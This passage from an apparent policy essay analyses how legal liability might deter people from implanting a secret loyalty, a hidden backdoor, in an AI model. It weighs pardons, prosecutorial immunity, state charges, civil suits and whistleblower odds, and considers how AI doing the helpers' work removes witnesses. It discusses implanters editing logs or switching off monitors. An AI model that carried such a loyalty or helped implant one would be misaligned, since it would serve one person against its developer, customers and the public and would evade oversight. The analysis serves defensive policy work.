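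The foreign state can also reduce the punishment by getting its agent out of the country before an arrest or bargaining for their release afterwards. In August 2024 the United States returned Vladislav Klyushin to Russia in a prisoner exchange, less than a year after a court in Boston sentenced him to nine years for trading on hacked corporate information. An infiltrator who expects similar help has less reason to fear a ten-year sentence.

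### When the beneficiary controls the prosecutors

A government official who orders a secret loyalty may want to stay in office or escape the usual limits on official power. The official signs no security claims, but would lose office and perhaps go to prison if an independent prosecutor learned of the order. If the official can influence prosecutors, that risk may be very small.

The president can pardon any federal crime after it has been committed, even before prosecutors bring charges. A pardon cannot cover future crimes, but a president who wants an AI system to be secretly loyal to them could privately promise to pardon the people who implant the loyalty. A single pardon can cover years of conduct. In December 2024, President Biden pardoned his son for any federal offences committed over almost 11 years.

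Presidents have also pardoned people convicted under the laws described here. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, whom a jury had convicted of misleading investors about the company's technology. Milton had not yet begun his four-year sentence.

An administration can also drop a case. Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser, pleaded guilty in 2017 to lying to the FBI under section 1001. The Justice Department asked to drop the case in May 2020, but the judge did not immediately agree, and Trump pardoned Flynn that November. If prosecutors decide not to bring charges, no judge has to approve the decision and the public may never hear of it.

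A president has further protection. The Justice Department's policy is not to charge a sitting president. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity for exercising their core constitutional powers, which include directing federal investigations and prosecutions. They have at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for unofficial ones. A president who ordered a developer to implant a loyalty might argue that choosing and directing the government's AI systems was an official act, and prosecutors could reply that secretly making those systems serve one person was unofficial.

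This immunity does not extend to the official who passes on the order, the executive who agrees or the engineer who trains the model. They would have to rely on the president to protect them. If they are certain of that protection, the chance of a federal charge is zero, and so is their expected sanction, however good the auditors are.

### What a pardon leaves in place

A presidential pardon does not cover state crimes. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that a state and the federal government can each prosecute the same conduct. California, where several leading developers are based, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer system and alter its data without permission. The law exempts acts that are reasonably necessary for an employee's work, but planting a secret loyalty would hardly qualify.

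State prosecutors would need a different charge, such as defrauding investors or local customers, because lying to a federal agency is not normally a state crime. Federal officials charged by a state can ask to move their cases to federal court and can claim immunity for acts within their duties. The federal government might also hold much of the evidence and refuse to share it.

An implanter who depends on a friendly president also risks being charged after that president leaves office. Under the usual federal time limits, someone who helps to implant a loyalty in 2027 could face charges until 2032, or 2034 for major fraud, while the current presidential term ends in January 2029. In California, prosecutors can generally charge felony fraud up to four years after its discovery, so they could still bring charges over a loyalty that had stayed hidden for a long time. A pardon would end the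 federal risk, but a helper cannot be sure of getting one. Pardoning an obscure engineer on a president's last day in office may draw attention to what the engineer did.

A pardon does not stop private lawsuits either. Customers, shareholders or the developer itself could sue the implanter under the lower civil standard of proof. They could also demand internal documents, which might reveal a loyalty that federal prosecutors had chosen to ignore. But plaintiffs can usually win only money, and insurance may cover part of it. Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act are not fully independent of the federal government, because the Justice Department can usually have them dismissed even if the whistleblower objects.

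These safeguards could frighten people who help a president for one or two terms. They would do little if the plot permanently captured the courts and state governments as well, but a plot on that scale would probably need a great many people to cooperate.

### The people a plot may need

The best argument for personal liability is that it could deter the people an implanter needs for help, even if it does not deter the implanter. A chief executive who wants a disloyal model may need an engineer to train it, a colleague to approve the data, someone to overlook a gap in the logs and a signer to vouch for the result. These helpers may have little to gain, and most have ordinary careers to lose. They resemble the audit partners and managers in the deterrence studies much more than the implanter does.

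Suppose each helper has a 10% chance of reporting the plot, whatever the others do. With ten helpers, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If personal liability and the hope of a reward raise each helper's chance to 20%, the chance of at least one report rises to 89%. A small change in how ordinary employees behave can therefore make the plot much more likely to be reported.

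A report also gives investigators a witness. If it raises the probability of detection from 0.3 to 0.65 and the probability of attribution from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected sanction rises from 0.6 years to about 2.3 years. A report made early enough would also stop the plot.

Helpers can obstruct the scheme without reporting it. An engineer can refuse to train the model, and a signer can refuse to sign unless shown the training records. The chief executive must then persuade someone else, and one more person knows that something is wrong.

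The False Claims Act also rewards whistleblowers. If the government recovered the full $40 million price of the model, the whistleblower's share would usually be $6 million to $12 million. That might tempt even a well-paid engineer. But a court can reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and someone convicted for taking part gets nothing.

Volkswagen's fraud fits this argument poorly, because it also needed many helpers, yet outside researchers first exposed it. Real helpers do not decide independently. The implanter will choose people who are loyal, frightened or unlikely to ask questions, and each may see only a harmless part of the work. For example, a colleague who approves a dataset without knowing its purpose has nothing to report.

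Liability can also keep helpers quiet. Someone who approved a dataset without reading it, and later realises what it was for, may fear that reporting the plot means admitting to a false approval. The longer that person waits, the worse the delay looks. The threat of prosecution is most useful before helpers have done anything wrong, when they have the least to lose by refusing.

Even so, this argument is stronger than the case for deterring implanters directly, because it only requires a few ordinary people to be unwilling to risk their careers for someone else's plan.

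### When AI does the helpers' work

The argument weakens if AI systems can do work that would otherwise need human helpers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats Anthropic's estimate that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development work. The company put the figure at under 1% in February 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems.

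Humans still supervise this work, so 26% does not mean that a quarter of the potential witnesses have gone. But the share has grown very quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

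If AI reduces the number of human helpers from ten to two, and each still has a 10% chance of reporting the plot, the chance of a report falls from 65% to 19%. If each has a 20% chance, it falls from 89% to 36%. A chief executive who could do everything with an AI system would have no human helper who might report the plot.

The threat of prosecution cannot make an AI system refuse to help implant a secret loyalty, because the system has no career or liberty to lose. A developer can train its systems to refuse or to alert someone, but senior staff, the people most likely to want such help, may have access to helpful-only versions.

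AI could also make a plot easier to investigate, because the implanter's instructions may survive in the system's logs, whereas a conversation between two colleagues may leave no record. Another AI system can read far more logs than any human reviewer. Anthropic already lists automated monitoring and reviews of code changes among its safeguards. Neither would help much if the implanter could edit the logs or switch off the monitor, so it matters a great deal whether someone outside the chief executive's control keeps a copy of the logs.

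The law can still require a human to sign a security claim, even if AI trained the model. But signers have always depended on other people to notice and report problems. If AI agents train the model, review the data and fill in the compliance questionnaire, there may be no engineer who has to choose between lying to the signer and telling the truth. An honest signer would then have to request the training records and have someone independent examine them, because there might be no colleague who knows enough to warn of a problem.
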